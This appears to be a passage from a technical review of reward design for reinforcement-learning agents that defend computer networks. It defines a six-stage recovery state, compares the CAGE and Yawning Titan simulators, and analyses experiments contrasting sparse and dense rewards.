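One of Hammar and colleagues' incidents involves two connected subnetworks of servers, all running Windows XP, an obsolete operating system. Alerts show that one server is infected with CryptoDefense ransomware and is contacting a machine the attacker controls. The ransomware may already be encrypting files. The reference response has six actions. Hammar and colleagues do not label them by stage, but each closely matches one component of recovery.

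| Action | Component completed | Recovery state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unplug the infected server and block all traffic to the attacker's machine | Containment | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2. Check both subnetworks for other hosts trying to contact that machine | Assessment | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3. Copy the server's entire hard drive | Preservation | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4. Wipe the drive, and disconnect and wipe any other infected machines | Eviction | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
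| 5. Upgrade every server to a supported operating system | Hardening | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| 6. Restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and monitor it | Restoration | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

The state changes after every action, but the CAGE 2 formula would reflect far fewer of these changes if the infected machine were one of its enterprise servers and the ransomware had root access. The penalty would be 1 point per step before the response began and would stay the same after each of the first three actions. It would fall to 0 when the defenders wiped the drive, apart from any penalty for a restore, and would not change after the upgrade or the return of the data.

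If action 2 reveals a second infected server, containment is not complete after action 1, because the second server is still connected. Action 3 copies only the first server's drive, so action 4, which would disconnect and wipe the second server, could destroy evidence on it.

### Cases that test the definition

Under this definition, a single action can complete two stages. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, Hammar and colleagues note that a suitable filter can contain the attack and cut off the attacker at the same time, so both components change from 0 to 1. In another of their examples, the defenders either upgrade the affected software and restart the service, or patch it while it runs. The live patch makes the restart unnecessary and shortens the plan from seven actions to six. Recovering from an intrusion that has lasted months usually takes separate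 actions, such as isolating hosts first and then removing malware or replacing passwords.

The definition also gives a sensible answer when services are running but stolen credentials still work. *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a planner for incident response, stresses that restored availability does not mean an incident is over, because the attacker may have left other ways back in. In this case restoration is complete but eviction is not, because the attacker still has access. The state is at best (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), and the recovery time continues to run. The answer is less clear with fractional values. If the defenders have replaced nine of ten stolen passwords, eviction might stand at 0.9, but the tenth could belong to an administrator and give the attacker control of everything. The fraction measures how much work the defenders have done, so it may greatly understate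 the remaining risk.

New evidence can reopen a stage that seemed finished. Suppose the defenders have completed all six stages for one server, and a week later an alert reveals malware on another. If the malware was there from the start, the assessment was incomplete and the defenders' record was wrong. If the attacker broke in again after the clean-up, the state of the network has worsened. In both cases a planner has to lower some components, and Jiang and colleagues explicitly let their planner return to earlier stages. The recovery time, however, runs only until all six components first reach 1. The defenders can only estimate the true recovery state, which is hidden like the true state of a network in a POMDP. If they measure recovery time from their own record, a careless assessment gives a shorter time than a thorough one.

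The definition's biggest problem is a machine that is wiped before anyone has copied its evidence. If the evidence existed only on that disk, preservation can never reach 1, so the network never reaches the final state, however secure it becomes, and the recovery time is infinite. Copies of logs elsewhere may save part of the evidence, but under a strict reading, partial evidence does not complete the stage. A usable definition would need a rule for lost evidence, such as closing the stage and recording the loss as a separate penalty. The penalty would have to be large, or a planner could save two hours in the 151-minute example by destroying the disks instead of copying them.

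### Many hosts at different stages

Six yes-or-no flags describe the whole network with only 2⁶ = 64 possible states. If an attacker has compromised ten hosts and the defenders have cleaned nine, the eviction flag is still "no", as it was when they had cleaned none. The flags do not show progress within a stage, much as the standard rewards do not reflect progress from one stage to the next.

Fractions solve only part of this. An eviction value of 0.9 can mean that the last compromised host is an unimportant workstation or that it is the server that runs the factory. Two fractions together can also mislead. In this invented example, eviction and hardening both stand at 0.5 across ten hosts:

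| | Hosts 1–5 | Hosts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | Cleaned and patched | Neither |
| Network B | Cleaned but not patched | Patched but still under the attacker's control |

Networks A and B have the same six-part state. In network A, five hosts need no further work of either kind. In network B, every host still needs work, and the attacker can retake the first five by the same route as before.

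Six flags for every host would distinguish the two networks. The 13 hosts of CAGE 2 would need 78 flags, which a neural network can take as inputs even though their combinations, about 3 × 10²³, are too many to list. Some stages are hard to track separately for each host, though. Assessment concerns the attack as a whole, and replacing one shared password can evict an attacker from many machines. Hammar and colleagues allow for other representations, such as dependency graphs, and Jiang and colleagues use a graph that links machines, malicious files and the defenders' past actions.

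### Which stages the gyms can represent

CAGE 4 keeps the main defensive actions of CAGE 2 and adds actions that block and reopen traffic between zones. Neither gym covers all six stages.

| Stage | CAGE 2 | CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No direct counterpart | Block traffic between zones |
| Assessment | Monitor, analyse | Monitor, analyse |
| Preservation | None | None |
| Eviction | Remove, restore | Remove, restore |
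| Hardening | None, unless decoys count | A block that closes the attacker's route, and perhaps decoys |
| Restoration | Restore | Restore, reopen traffic |

The defender's actions in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 correspond loosely to containment and eviction. In CAGE 2, the defender can stop an attack from spreading only by cleaning the machines it spreads from, so containment and eviction are the same action. In CAGE 4, the defender can block traffic between whole zones but cannot isolate one machine from its neighbours. In both gyms, eviction means only cleaning a machine.

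Sources disagree about decoys. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) counts them as hardening. Hammar and colleagues left them out when they tested their planner on CAGE 2, on the grounds that decoys serve prevention, not response. Timing may explain part of the difference. If the defender cleans a host and then places a decoy on it, a repeat of the attack is less likely, but the vulnerable service is still there.

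Yawning Titan covers more of the recovery process than the other two gyms. Its defender can isolate single nodes, reduce their vulnerability and clean them. Preserving evidence is the only part of recovery for which it has no corresponding action.

The attacker also has a permanent foothold in CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. This makes complete eviction impossible, so recovery time by the strict definition is infinite for every policy. Using the six-part state in these gyms requires first excluding the foothold and the missing stages.

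### Measuring performance over time

Research on resilience instead plots how well a system works before, during and after an attack. Huang and colleagues take three measures from this curve. T is the time from the first successful attack until performance has recovered as far as it will, M is the largest loss of performance in that period, and D is the loss that remains at the end. If an attack at 9:00 cuts a factory's output to 40 per cent of normal, and output settles at 90 per cent by 17:00, then T is 8 hours, M is 60 percentage points and D is 10 percentage points.

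Other researchers use the area under the performance curve, which amounts to average performance. An average ignores the curve's shape, so losing 80 points for one hour counts the same as losing 10 points for eight hours. Cadet and colleagues cite a more basic objection from the resilience researchers Kott and Linkov, who argue that such a generic measure is insufficient until someone defines "performance" in terms of what the organisation needs.

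Performance and the recovery state can also move in opposite directions. Disconnecting an infected server helps contain the attack but may take a service offline. Restarting the server improves performance even if the attacker can still log in.

Cadet and colleagues built a measure of this type for CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE 2. Their networks have three or four subnets and three critical servers, which handle authentication, a database and a website for a payroll system. In each time window, they calculate the drop in resilience as

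ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Nⱼ is the number of times the attacker disrupts server j in the window. The index i runs over the goals of confidentiality, availability and integrity. The weight wᵢ is the importance of goal i, and cost(i, j) is the harm to that goal from one disruption of server j. Dividing by the largest drop possible in the window puts the result between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the attacker disrupts the website in 30 of 100 steps. Each disruption lowers availability and integrity by 1 each and leaves confidentiality unchanged, and the largest possible drop is 100. With equal weights, the result is (30 + 30) / 3 / 100 = 0.2. If availability has a weight of 0.8 and integrity and confidentiality have 0.1 each, the same attack gives 0.27.

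Cadet and colleagues consider a window as long as the episode too coarse, because it loses information about recovery, and a single step too fine to show a pattern. A window of a tenth of the episode worked well. When they ran 100 attacks against a defender trained with PPO, the normalised drop rose to about 0.2 on average and then declined as the defender recovered, but it reached about 0.4 in 16 per cent of the attacks. The shorter window showed when the losses occurred and ended, which one total per episode would not have done.

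They also compared five defenders against a randomised version of the B-line attacker.

| Defender | Behaviour | Average disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts and does nothing else | 964 |
| Restore | Restores hosts with suspicious processes, by a fixed rule | 837 |
| PPO | Chooses freely among its actions | 99 |
| Blue-R | Trained with PPO, but has to remove or restore once it finds a compromised host | 29 |
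| Blue-RD | As Blue-R, but also places decoys when it sees no compromise | 2 |

The evidence for prompt recovery comes from comparing PPO with Blue-R. Both used the same algorithm and settings, but Blue-R had to make repairs immediately, which reduced disruptions by about 70 per cent. Adding decoys prevented most of the remaining disruptions. The methods ranked in the same order on all five networks, with 100 attacks on each.

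The reward may explain part of the gap. As in CAGE 2, the penalty for a restore gave the unrestricted agent an immediate reason to delay repairs, which Blue-R could not do. Cadet and colleagues did not test this explanation. The restriction also made training converge faster, which may have helped Blue-R regardless of the reward.

"Prompt recovery" in this experiment means cleaning individual hosts quickly. The resilience measure counts disruptions of the three servers, so an attacker who controlled every machine would not lower it until they disrupted a server. The gym also had no evidence to lose and no passwords to change, so it lacked the main reasons a real team has to wait before wiping a machine.

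## How a coarse reward differs from a sparse one

A reward can fail to guide recovery in several ways, each with its own remedy. A sparse reward comes too rarely for an agent to find it, and a delayed reward comes long after the action that earned it. A coarse reward is the same for networks at different stages of recovery, and a misaligned reward is higher for the wrong behaviour. These problems overlap, and one reward can have several of them at once.

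### Sparse, delayed, coarse and misaligned

A sparse reward is zero except in a few states or events. For example, a defender might earn a point only when the network is clean. A delayed reward arrives some time after the action that caused it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the literature often confuses the two. Actions with delayed rewards may still have frequent consequences. If every restore took five steps and earned a point on completion, a defender that restored often would collect points regularly, each five steps late. When rewards are sparse, most actions have little influence on the outcome, for instance because only one sequence of actions reaches the goal.

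*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) defines the terms differently. It calls a reward delayed only if it comes at the end of the episode, and sparse if it comes late but before the end. A single reward at the end of an episode is then delayed but not sparse, although it is both by the definitions above.

"Coarse" has no standard definition. Writers use it loosely for anything with too little detail. Cadet and colleagues, for example, used it for a time window too long to show recovery. As a working definition, a reward is coarse if it gives the same value to situations that differ in how far recovery has advanced. For a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, only the final situations are compared.

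| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 point when all six stages of recovery are complete, otherwise 0 | One payment at the end of the episode, equal to the share of stages completed |
| Dense | −1 per step for every compromised host | −1 per step for every unfinished stage |

The penalty per compromised host falls as the defender cleans machines, so it reflects progress in eviction. It is coarse because it stays the same when the defender contains the attack, works out its scope or copies the evidence. A reward can therefore be fine-grained for one stage and coarse for the others. Hicks and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a reward makes very different network states equivalent. Their example is restoring a user host and restoring an operational server.

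A coarse reward gives different policies the same score, whereas a misaligned reward ranks them in the wrong order. Yawning Titan's reward is misaligned when a defender scores more by stopping after one of four repairs than by making all four. A tie can easily become a wrong ranking. For example, if copying a disk earns no reward but takes a step, and each step carries a one-point penalty, an agent that skips the copy scores higher.

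A dense reward can be uninformative. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that adding a positive constant to a sparse reward makes it dense without adding any useful information. If every episode lasts 100 steps, an extra point per step raises every policy's undiscounted return by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. A constant matters if the agent's actions determine when the episode ends. With a penalty of 1 per step, for example, an agent that finishes sooner loses fewer points in total.

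### The argument against coarse rewards

The argument that coarse rewards prevent agents from learning to recover a network has three premises:

1. Partial recovery matters, so a policy that completes five stages is better than one that completes none.
2. A coarse reward gives both policies the same return.
3. Training on return cannot favour one of two policies that have the same return.

If all three are true, an agent trained on a coarse reward has no incentive to complete any of the stages unless it can complete them all.

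Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because training maximises expected return. If two actions always lead to the same return, training favours one over the other only by chance. An agent may still end up with the better policy through its random starting weights or random exploration, but the reward would not prevent it from drifting away from that policy.

Premise 1 is usually true, though some stages are worth more than others on their own. Even if the rest of the response fails, containment limits the damage and a copied disk remains useful. Restoring a service may achieve little while the attacker can still log in. Partial recovery is also more valuable if a human team may take over, since the team starts from the state the agent left. If recovery always finishes and only the total time counts, the early stages matter only as steps towards full recovery.

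A coarse reward gives two different situations the same reward at one step, but the return adds up all the rewards that follow. Two defenders may each lose 1 point per step for a compromised server, but the one further ahead in recovery will stop losing points sooner. Whether their returns differ depends on how the episode ends, on discounting and on whether the agent ever finishes recovery.

### When a single final reward is enough

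Suppose an episode ends when all six stages are complete, and the agent receives 1 point then and nothing earlier. Without discounting, its return is 1 whether it takes 6 steps or 600. *Exercise Solutions* reproduces a textbook exercise in which a robot receives this reward for escaping from a maze. The robot doesn't get better at escaping, partly because a quick escape earns no more than a slow one.

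There are several ways to make speed count without rewarding any stage separately:

- With a discount factor of 0.99, completing recovery on step 6 is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 at the start, and completing it on step 60 is worth 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.553.
- With a penalty of 1 for every step until recovery is complete, the returns are −6 and −60.
- In an episode with a fixed length of 100 steps, and 1 point for every step that ends with the network recovered, the returns are 95 and 41.

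The agent's value function can then learn to measure progress. The table gives the correct values for an agent that completes one stage per step.

| Stages complete | Value with a final reward of 1 and γ = 0.99 | Value with −1 per step and no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.961 | −5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.980 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.990 | −2 |
| 5 | 1.000 | −1 |

Each reward is the same for a network with one stage complete as for a network with four, but the values differ. With the step penalty, the value of a state is the negative of the recovery time-to-go, which is the expected number of steps until every stage is complete. An action that completes a stage takes the agent to a state with a higher value, so it ranks above an action that achieves nothing, even though both earn the same immediate reward.

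If the episode also ends when the attacker controls the whole network, a penalty of 1 per step can give a quick defeat a better score than a slower recovery. For example, losing in three steps scores −3, which is better than the −6 for recovering in six.

Learning can also be slow even when the policy that maximises the reward is the intended one. With the final reward, the values of neighbouring stages differ by only about 0.01, and errors in the agent's estimates can hide such a small difference. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied this in a chain of 60 states that the agent has to cross from end to end. Using a discount factor of 0.95, they calculated the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It was about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal and about 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step.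 The agent learned faster with the penalty. Both rewards are coarse, because each gives the same reward in the second state as in the fiftieth, so coarseness cannot explain the difference in speed.

Adding detail to a reward may not help the agent learn. Sowerby and colleagues combined a step penalty with a reward at the goal, then reduced the penalty from 1 to 0.7 at every third state as a bonus for reaching a milestone. The agent learned more slowly with these equal bonuses than without them. Bonuses that rose towards the goal worked better than equal ones. Among rewards with a separate value for every state, one with an action gap close to zero did much worse than one designed to guide the agent.

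### When the episode ends too soon

Premise 2 is true if every episode ends before recovery can be completed. Suppose recovery takes at least six steps and each episode lasts five. An agent that completes five of the six stages and an agent that does nothing both receive 0 under the final reward and −5 under the step penalty. More training cannot change this, because no episode contains a completed recovery. A reward equal to the share of stages completed would distinguish them, giving 5/6 to the first agent and 0 to the second.

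Hicks and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn about consequences that fall outside the episode, and that a fixed episode length biases it towards short-term gains. They recommend considering tasks without a fixed end when attackers remain in a network for months. Real recovery raises the same difficulty, because an episode long enough for the defender to isolate a server may be far too short to rebuild it.

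The tie disappears if the agent completes recovery even occasionally. An agent that is further ahead at each point will then finish before the cut-off more often, so its expected return is higher. A designer could lengthen the episodes, or start some of them with a partly recovered network so that the final reward is one or two actions away. Those later starts would also let the agent practise the last stages, which it would otherwise rarely reach.

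### Stages that need no reward of their own

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. By that standard, a stage that speeds up recovery needs no separate reward, because the agent already benefits from the shorter recovery. The agent can also skip the stage when an incident does not require it. This reasoning does not cover stages that do not speed up recovery. The table shows how each stage would help an agent rewarded only for a clean network.

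| Stage | Benefit to the agent |
|---|---|
| Containment | Fewer machines to clean, if the attacker can spread |
| Assessment | Finds the machines that still need cleaning |
| Preservation | Usually none, and it takes time |
| Eviction | Cleans the machines, which earns the reward |
| Hardening | Prevents a second break-in, if the attacker returns before the episode ends |
| Restoration | None, unless the reward also counts working services |

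Whether the agent can learn the value of hardening depends on when the episode ends. If it ends as soon as the network is clean, the attacker has no time to return, so closing its route earns no reward. If the episode continues and the attacker tries the same route again, hardening prevents later losses and the agent can learn its value.

Preserving evidence is the clearest case of a stage that the agent has no reason to learn. Suppose a recovery takes 151 minutes, including 120 minutes to copy the disks as evidence, and the agent loses 1 point per minute until the network is secure and its services are running. It scores −151 if it copies the disks and −31 if it does not. Skipping the copy is the worse policy but scores 120 points higher, so more training would make the agent skip it more reliably.

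Collecting evidence can speed up recovery. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) includes an example in which the defenders copy a database server's disks and memory, partly to get the data they need to remove the attacker thoroughly. If a simulator modelled that benefit, an agent could learn to collect evidence that helped remove the attacker. The agent would still have no reason to keep evidence needed only for a court, an insurer or a later investigation.

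One solution is to reward preservation separately. Another is to require a copy of the evidence before an episode counts as recovered, so that the agent receives its final reward only when all six stages are complete. Skipping the copy then saves no time. An agent that wipes the only copy of the evidence loses the final reward, and it can learn from such failures to copy first and wipe afterwards. The simulator would need an action for copying evidence and a time limit that leaves room for it.

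### Finding six right actions by chance

An agent can't learn from a correct final reward until it receives it. In this invented example, recovery has six stages that the agent must complete in order. At every step it chooses one of ten actions at random, and only one of them completes the next stage. The average time to finish depends on what the other nine actions do.

| Effect of the nine wrong actions | Average number of steps to complete all six stages |
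|---|---|
| All nine do nothing | 60 |
| One undoes all progress and eight do nothing | 630 |
| Each undoes the most recent stage | 747,330 |
| Each undoes all progress | 1,111,110 |

If errors do nothing, each stage takes ten attempts on average, and six stages take 60. If any error undoes all progress, the agent needs six right choices in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of steps needed to complete k stages from the beginning. The agent first has to complete k − 1 stages and then make one more choice, which is right one time in ten. It therefore has to repeat the whole attempt ten times on average:

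E(k) = 10 × (E(k − 1) + 1), with E(0) = 0

This gives 10, 110, 1,110 and so on, up to 1,111,110 for six stages. Every row of the table uses the same reward, so the range comes entirely from the consequences of mistakes.

A random agent's chance of completing recovery also depends on episode length. If errors have no effect, it completes recovery in about 94 per cent of 100-step episodes, but in only about 7 per cent of 30-step episodes. If any error undoes all progress, it succeeds in about one 100-step episode in 12,000. Bates and colleagues trained their agents on CAGE 2 for 25,000 episodes of 100 steps. At that rate, a random agent would find the final reward about twice.

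Real incidents lie somewhere between these extremes. Gao and colleagues instruct their language model that a completed stage can never become incomplete, so in its predictions a wrong action wastes time but doesn't undo progress. On a real network, reconnecting an infected server can undo containment, and wiping a disk can make preservation permanently impossible. If one of the ten actions at every stage permanently ruined the recovery, a random agent would be as likely to choose that action as the right one, and would complete all six stages in at most (1/2)⁶, or one in 64, of its episodes.

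Rewarding each stage would help greatly when a mistake sends the agent back to the start. Suppose an agent remembers a right action after one success. To find the next one, it repeats the k actions it knows and then tries one at random. Each attempt takes k + 1 steps, and the agent needs ten attempts on average. Six stages therefore take 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 210 steps, compared with 1.1 million without stage rewards. When mistakes have no effect, the same agent needs 60 steps with or without stage rewards, because it keeps its progress either way.

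A coarse reward can also make the search much shorter. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) analyses Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, with a table of values instead of a neural network. Sowerby and colleagues summarise the result for a table that starts at zero. With a reward only at the goal, every estimate stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance, which can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for each step, the estimates for tried actions become negative while those for untried actions stay at zero, so the agent moves on to untried actions. It then needs a number of steps at most on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

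The six-stage example has 10 actions and 7 states (0 to 6 stages complete), which gives 10 × 7² = 490. This figure leaves out a constant factor but is far below 1.1 million. The step penalty is the same at every stage. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that changing the starting values can also make the search tractable without changing the reward.

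*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) gives experimental support from MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. With a penalty of 1 per step, exploration was no longer the main limit on learning. Returning the car to its start at random times made little difference, and doing so very often slightly harmed its performance.

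These results may not carry over to cyber defence. The calculation for a table of values assumes that each action always has the same result and that the agent can tell which state it is in. In CAGE 2, actions can fail by chance and the observation does not record the stages of recovery. A neural network also shares its estimates between similar situations, so a penalty for one action can lower the estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

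Random exploration is often good enough, however. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) bounds the amount of experience an agent needs. The bound grows exponentially only with the "effective horizon", the number of steps the agent must look ahead, which is usually much shorter than the episode. In many test environments, an agent can choose the best action by estimating how well random behaviour would do after each one, with little or no further lookahead.

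In the six-stage example, if errors do nothing, random behaviour takes on average 60 more steps from the start and 50 after one stage is complete, so the right first action is easy to identify from its results. If any error undoes everything, the averages are 1,111,110 and 1,111,100 steps. The difference is still ten steps, but it is tiny compared with the variation between attempts, so the right first action is much harder to identify.

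### Three different failures

**The reward omits something the designers want.** An agent that skips the evidence has learned what its reward favours. Designers can test for this by writing a policy by hand that completes all six stages and comparing its return with the trained agent's. If the trained agent has the higher return because it left out a stage, more training will not help. The designers have to change the reward or the end condition, and perhaps add the missing action to the simulator.

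**The agent rarely reaches the reward.** In this case, the hand-written policy has the higher return, but the agent has received the final reward too rarely to learn from it. The agent needs better exploration, easier starting points or more guidance.

An agent finds a sparse reward more easily when an episode begins in the desired state. Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards for network defence partly because episodes can start with a clean network, and Bates and colleagues attribute some of their success to this. An agent rewarded for a clean network can then earn reward from the first step and learn which actions keep the network clean. In a recovery task, the network starts out compromised, and the agent has to repair it before receiving any reward.

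An agent can also lose a signal it had at first. Bates and colleagues note that if the only reward is a penalty when every machine is compromised, the penalty becomes rarer as the defender improves. The agent then has less and less to learn from, even though the attacker may still control most of the network.

Two agents can receive the same score even if they have learned different things. Gao and colleagues count each useful action in a recovery plan as 1 unit of time and assign 20 units to any plan that does not complete recovery. A plan that lacks only restoration therefore scores the same as a plan that achieves nothing.

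Suppose two planners each handle ten incidents, and a failure counts as 20 actions. Both solve nine incidents in five actions each and fail the tenth, so both average (9 × 5 + 20) / 10 = 6.5, even though one planner's failed plan may have contained the attack and evicted the attacker while the other's did neither. This scoring also treats a failure as equivalent to fifteen extra actions, which would be hard to justify for every incident.

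This score cannot have harmed the language model's training, because the model learned from labelled examples of incidents and responses. The score only limits what a comparison of planners can show. Gao and colleagues also found similar failure rates across the methods, but a failure rate does not show how far each failed plan got. Recording the six stages at the end of every plan would show this without retraining.

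## Experiments comparing sparse and dense rewards

Much of the direct evidence on reward design for network defence comes from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who published three sets of experiments between 2023 and 2026. The first varied the penalties in CAGE 2, and no set of penalties was clearly best. The other two compared sparse rewards with dense ones, and in most settings the best agents had learned from a sparse reward for keeping the network clean.

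### Changing the penalties in CAGE 2

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, started from the CAGE 2 competition's winning agent, which combines PPO with a fixed rule for choosing the most effective decoy. The organisers had fixed two bugs since the competition, and the agent retrained on the corrected version averaged −16.0 over 100 steps against B-line, compared with −13.8 before.

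They then varied the training reward and trained each variant 15 times for 75,000 episodes. They scored every agent on the original CAGE 2 reward, whichever reward it was trained on.

| Reward used in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
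| Penalties of 1 and 10 multiplied by 10, penalty of 0.1 unchanged | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Bonus of 0.1 whenever the reward would be 0 | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| Bonus of 1 whenever the reward would be 0 | −15.85 | −17.21 |
| Original penalties plus curiosity | −18.13 | −18.97 |

Dividing every penalty by 10 divides every policy's return by 10, so the best policy stays the same. However, the agent's score against Meander fell from −17.0 to −43.7, so the size of the penalties affected how well it learned. Larger penalties made the agents learn faster at first against B-line, but their final scores did not differ significantly from the original agent's.

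The bonuses made no significant difference against B-line, and the larger one slightly lowered the score against Meander. Curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly, lowered the score against both attackers. Foley and colleagues had earlier found that it helped against B-line. Bates and colleagues suggest that, after the bug fixes and the better choice of decoys, the agent had nothing useful left to discover through curiosity.

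The 2023 paper calls the CAGE 2 reward sparse, but the group's 2026 paper classes it as dense. Both labels are defensible because a strong defender receives a reward of 0 at many steps, while a weak one is penalised at nearly every step.

### Compromises hidden within a step

Agents trained on different rewards have to be compared using a common score. The original CAGE 2 reward is poorly suited to this because it favours agents trained on it and doesn't count any machine that the attacker takes and loses within a single step.

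The ground truth score avoids both problems. At each step Bates and colleagues count the compromised nodes partway through the step and again at the end, and take the larger number:

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

In one example, the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step, and the defender then cleans one, leaving two at the end. A reward based on the end of the step would count two nodes, but the ground truth score, where lower is better, uses the higher count, max(3, 2) = 3.

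The score requires a complete list of compromised machines, which only a simulator can supply. It also treats every machine as equally important. That is reasonable in Yawning Titan, where the nodes in these experiments differ only in position, but less so in CAGE 2, where one server runs the factory.

### Three rewards in Yawning Titan

An earlier version of the score appeared in the group's second study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025). The group trained PPO agents in Yawning Titan on the line networks of 2 to 50 nodes described above. The attacker struck in 90 per cent of steps and did nothing in the rest. Each agent learned from one of three rewards: +1 when no node was compromised, −1 when every node was compromised, or −1 for each compromised node.

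When the attacker moved first, the +1 reward produced the best possible result at every network size, an average of 0.9 compromised nodes. The attacker took the entry node in nine steps out of ten, and the defender cleaned it before the step ended. With the per-node penalty, the average rose from 0.9 in the smallest network to 7.7 in the largest.

The result changed when the defender moved first and could only scan and restore:

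| Nodes in the network | +1 for a clean network | −1 per compromised node |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The dense reward gave the better defence in networks with 10 or more nodes. Bates and colleagues explain that the attacker now acted after the defender, so the network could be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker had done nothing. That happened in one step out of ten, which made the sparse reward too rare to learn from easily.

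Decoys removed this obstacle, because a decoy placed at the start of a step can stop the attack that follows. With decoys available, agents trained on the sparse reward kept networks of every size up to 20 nodes clean. On the 50-node network, they averaged 1.36 compromised nodes, compared with 8.42 for agents trained on the dense reward.

### Five rewards and two gyms

Bates and colleagues extended this design in the 2026 study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested five rewards in Yawning Titan and four in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2. In MiniCAGE, they used the B-line attacker.

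| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
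| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan they used three turn orders: attacker first, defender first, and "random". The random order starts each episode with one of the first two, chosen at random, then alternates between them at each step, so the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond.

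Three further measures describe reliability and risk:

- **Dispersion across time (DT)** is the amount by which performance jumps up and down during training. It takes the change between successive points on the training curve, finds the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) within a sliding window, and averages over the runs.
- **Dispersion across runs (DR′)** compares the 25 finished agents. It averages each run's reward over the last fifth of training, subtracts the mean, divides by σ, and takes the interquartile range.
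- **Risk across rollouts (RF)** is the average over the worst 5 per cent of test results. If the five worst results out of 100 are 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 compromised nodes, the risk value is 3.

Both dispersion measures are hard to compare between rewards. As defined, DT is in the units of the training reward, so a reward with a wider range will tend to give a higher DT. If σ is the standard deviation across runs, DR′ stays the same even when every gap between agents doubles.

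### Results in Yawning Titan

These are the average numbers of compromised nodes for PPO agents that could place decoys, across all three turn orders.

| Nodes | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Dense negative | Complex dense negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 3.59 | 1.28 | see below |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 7.47 | 3.21 | 4.03 |
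| 20 | 1.87 | 0.69 | 12.43 | 8.19 | 8.46 |
| 50 | 9.75 | 6.58 | 26.76 | 17.78 | 16.06 |
| Average | 2.69 | 2.00 | 10.29 | 6.29 | 6.21 |

The paper gives 8.73 for the missing entry, which is impossible in a five-node network. The overall average of 6.21 implies a value of about 1.65, so the error does not appear to affect the main comparison.

The two best rewards also carried less risk. In the worst 5 per cent of results, the attacker held 2.87 nodes under the sparse positive reward and 2.16 under the sparse positive-negative reward, compared with more than 6.5 under either dense reward. In the 50-node network, with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these two sparse rewards found the best possible policy, while no agent trained on a dense reward did.

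The random order was much harder. In the 50-node network, the attacker held an average of 18 nodes under the sparse positive-negative reward, 27 under the sparse positive reward and 32 under the dense negative reward. The best agent trained on each sparse reward kept the average below one node, which shows that good policies existed, but most training runs did not produce them.

The overall ranking was similar with DQN, where the two best sparse rewards averaged 1.48 and 1.12 compromised nodes and the dense ones averaged 3.80 and 5.44. But when the defender moved first, the dense negative reward was the best of the five, with 0.77 compromised nodes compared with 1.25 for the next best. The paper's statement that one of the two sparse rewards always produced the best DQN agent is therefore too strong.

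### Why the sparse penalty fails

The sparse negative reward is −1 only when the attacker holds every node. It is coarse as well as sparse, because a defender that saves one node in a network of 50 receives the same reward as one that saves all 50.

When the attacker moved first and decoys were available, agents trained on this reward earned an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though the attacker held 9.3 nodes on average. More training on the same reward could not have helped them, because their return could not increase.

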